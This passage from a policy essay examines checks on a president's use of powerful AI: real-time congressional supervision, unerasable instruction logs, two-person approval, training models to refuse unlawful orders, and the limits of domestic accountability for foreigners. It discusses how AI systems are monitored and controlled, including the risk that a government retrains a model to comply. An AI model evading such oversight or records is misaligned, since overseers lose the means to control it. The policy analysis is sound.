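Oversight by Congress and the courts would last longer than any one appointment. Amodei has suggested that very powerful military AI may need immediate supervision from outside the executive branch. The supervisors would need to see what the systems are doing in real time. They would also need good AI of their own, since a committee with twenty staff can't check the work of a million copies of a model. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing capabilities widely partly for this reason. Congress also controls the money, which is a strong power as long as members know what they are paying for. Almost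 none of them knew during the atomic project.

Secret misuse would be harder if every instruction to a powerful AI system left a record that nobody in the executive branch could erase, and if sensitive instructions needed approval from two people. As with nuclear weapons, a second approval protects most when the president is reckless, provided the president can't choose the second person. Someone independent also has to read the records. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside government agencies. That September a judge ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

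The most ambitious idea is to train AI to refuse unlawful orders. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. American soldiers must disobey plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A model could follow a similar standard. It would refuse in clear cases, obey court rulings, and report doubtful orders to an inspector or to Congress.

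If this worked, a president would face millions of AI copies that refuse as Richardson did, with no third official in line to carry out the order. But all the copies would share the same training, so a mistake in it would affect every copy at once. Amodei calls training AI to follow instructions "more an art than a science", and the same is true of training it to refuse. Outsiders would also need to inspect the AI, as they would for a foreclosure guarantee, because the government could retrain it to comply.

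The appeals court's ruling adds a legal difficulty. The majority counted Anthropic's ability to build restrictions into Claude as a reason to fear the company, and refusing unlawful orders is one such restriction. Anthropic could reply that the model is still available for "all lawful uses", but the model would then be judging what is lawful, and the Pentagon wants to decide that itself. Congress could settle the matter by requiring every supplier's models to refuse unlawful orders. No company would then lose business over the refusals, and the Pentagon couldn't avoid them by switching suppliers.

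A president could veto that law, and one who wanted to abuse AI would have good reason to. The law is more likely to pass while neither party knows who will hold office when the technology arrives. Republicans and Democrats each expect to be in opposition eventually, so both have a selfish reason to limit the presidency now.

### People without a vote

Even if all these checks worked perfectly, they would make the government answer only to Americans, because foreigners can't vote in American elections. Suppose a trade policy backed by an AI monopoly gave each of 340 million Americans $1,000 and cost each of the 7.9 billion people elsewhere $100. Americans would gain $340 billion and everyone else would lose $790 billion. A president could win re-election fairly on that policy, even with the courts and the press working as they should.

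In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms allowed intelligence work on foreigners. American law makes a similar distinction. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the constitutional limit on searches doesn't protect a foreigner's property abroad, and Congress lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants.

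American voters sometimes care about people abroad, and foreign governments can lobby in Washington. Domestic checks also help foreigners indirectly by making a reckless president easier to stop, so other governments may take them as a sign of restraint. But voters can be reckless too. In March 2003 about seven in ten Americans supported the invasion of Iraq, and in 2004 voters re-elected the president who had ordered it, so his accountability to them did not protect the Iraqis who died.

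Domestic and international checks on the United States gave Nicaragua limited protection in the 1980s. The Central Intelligence Agency helped to mine its harbours in 1984 and supported rebels against its government. Congress objected and cut off military aid to the rebels, but White House officials secretly kept them supplied, partly with money from arms sales to Iran. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.
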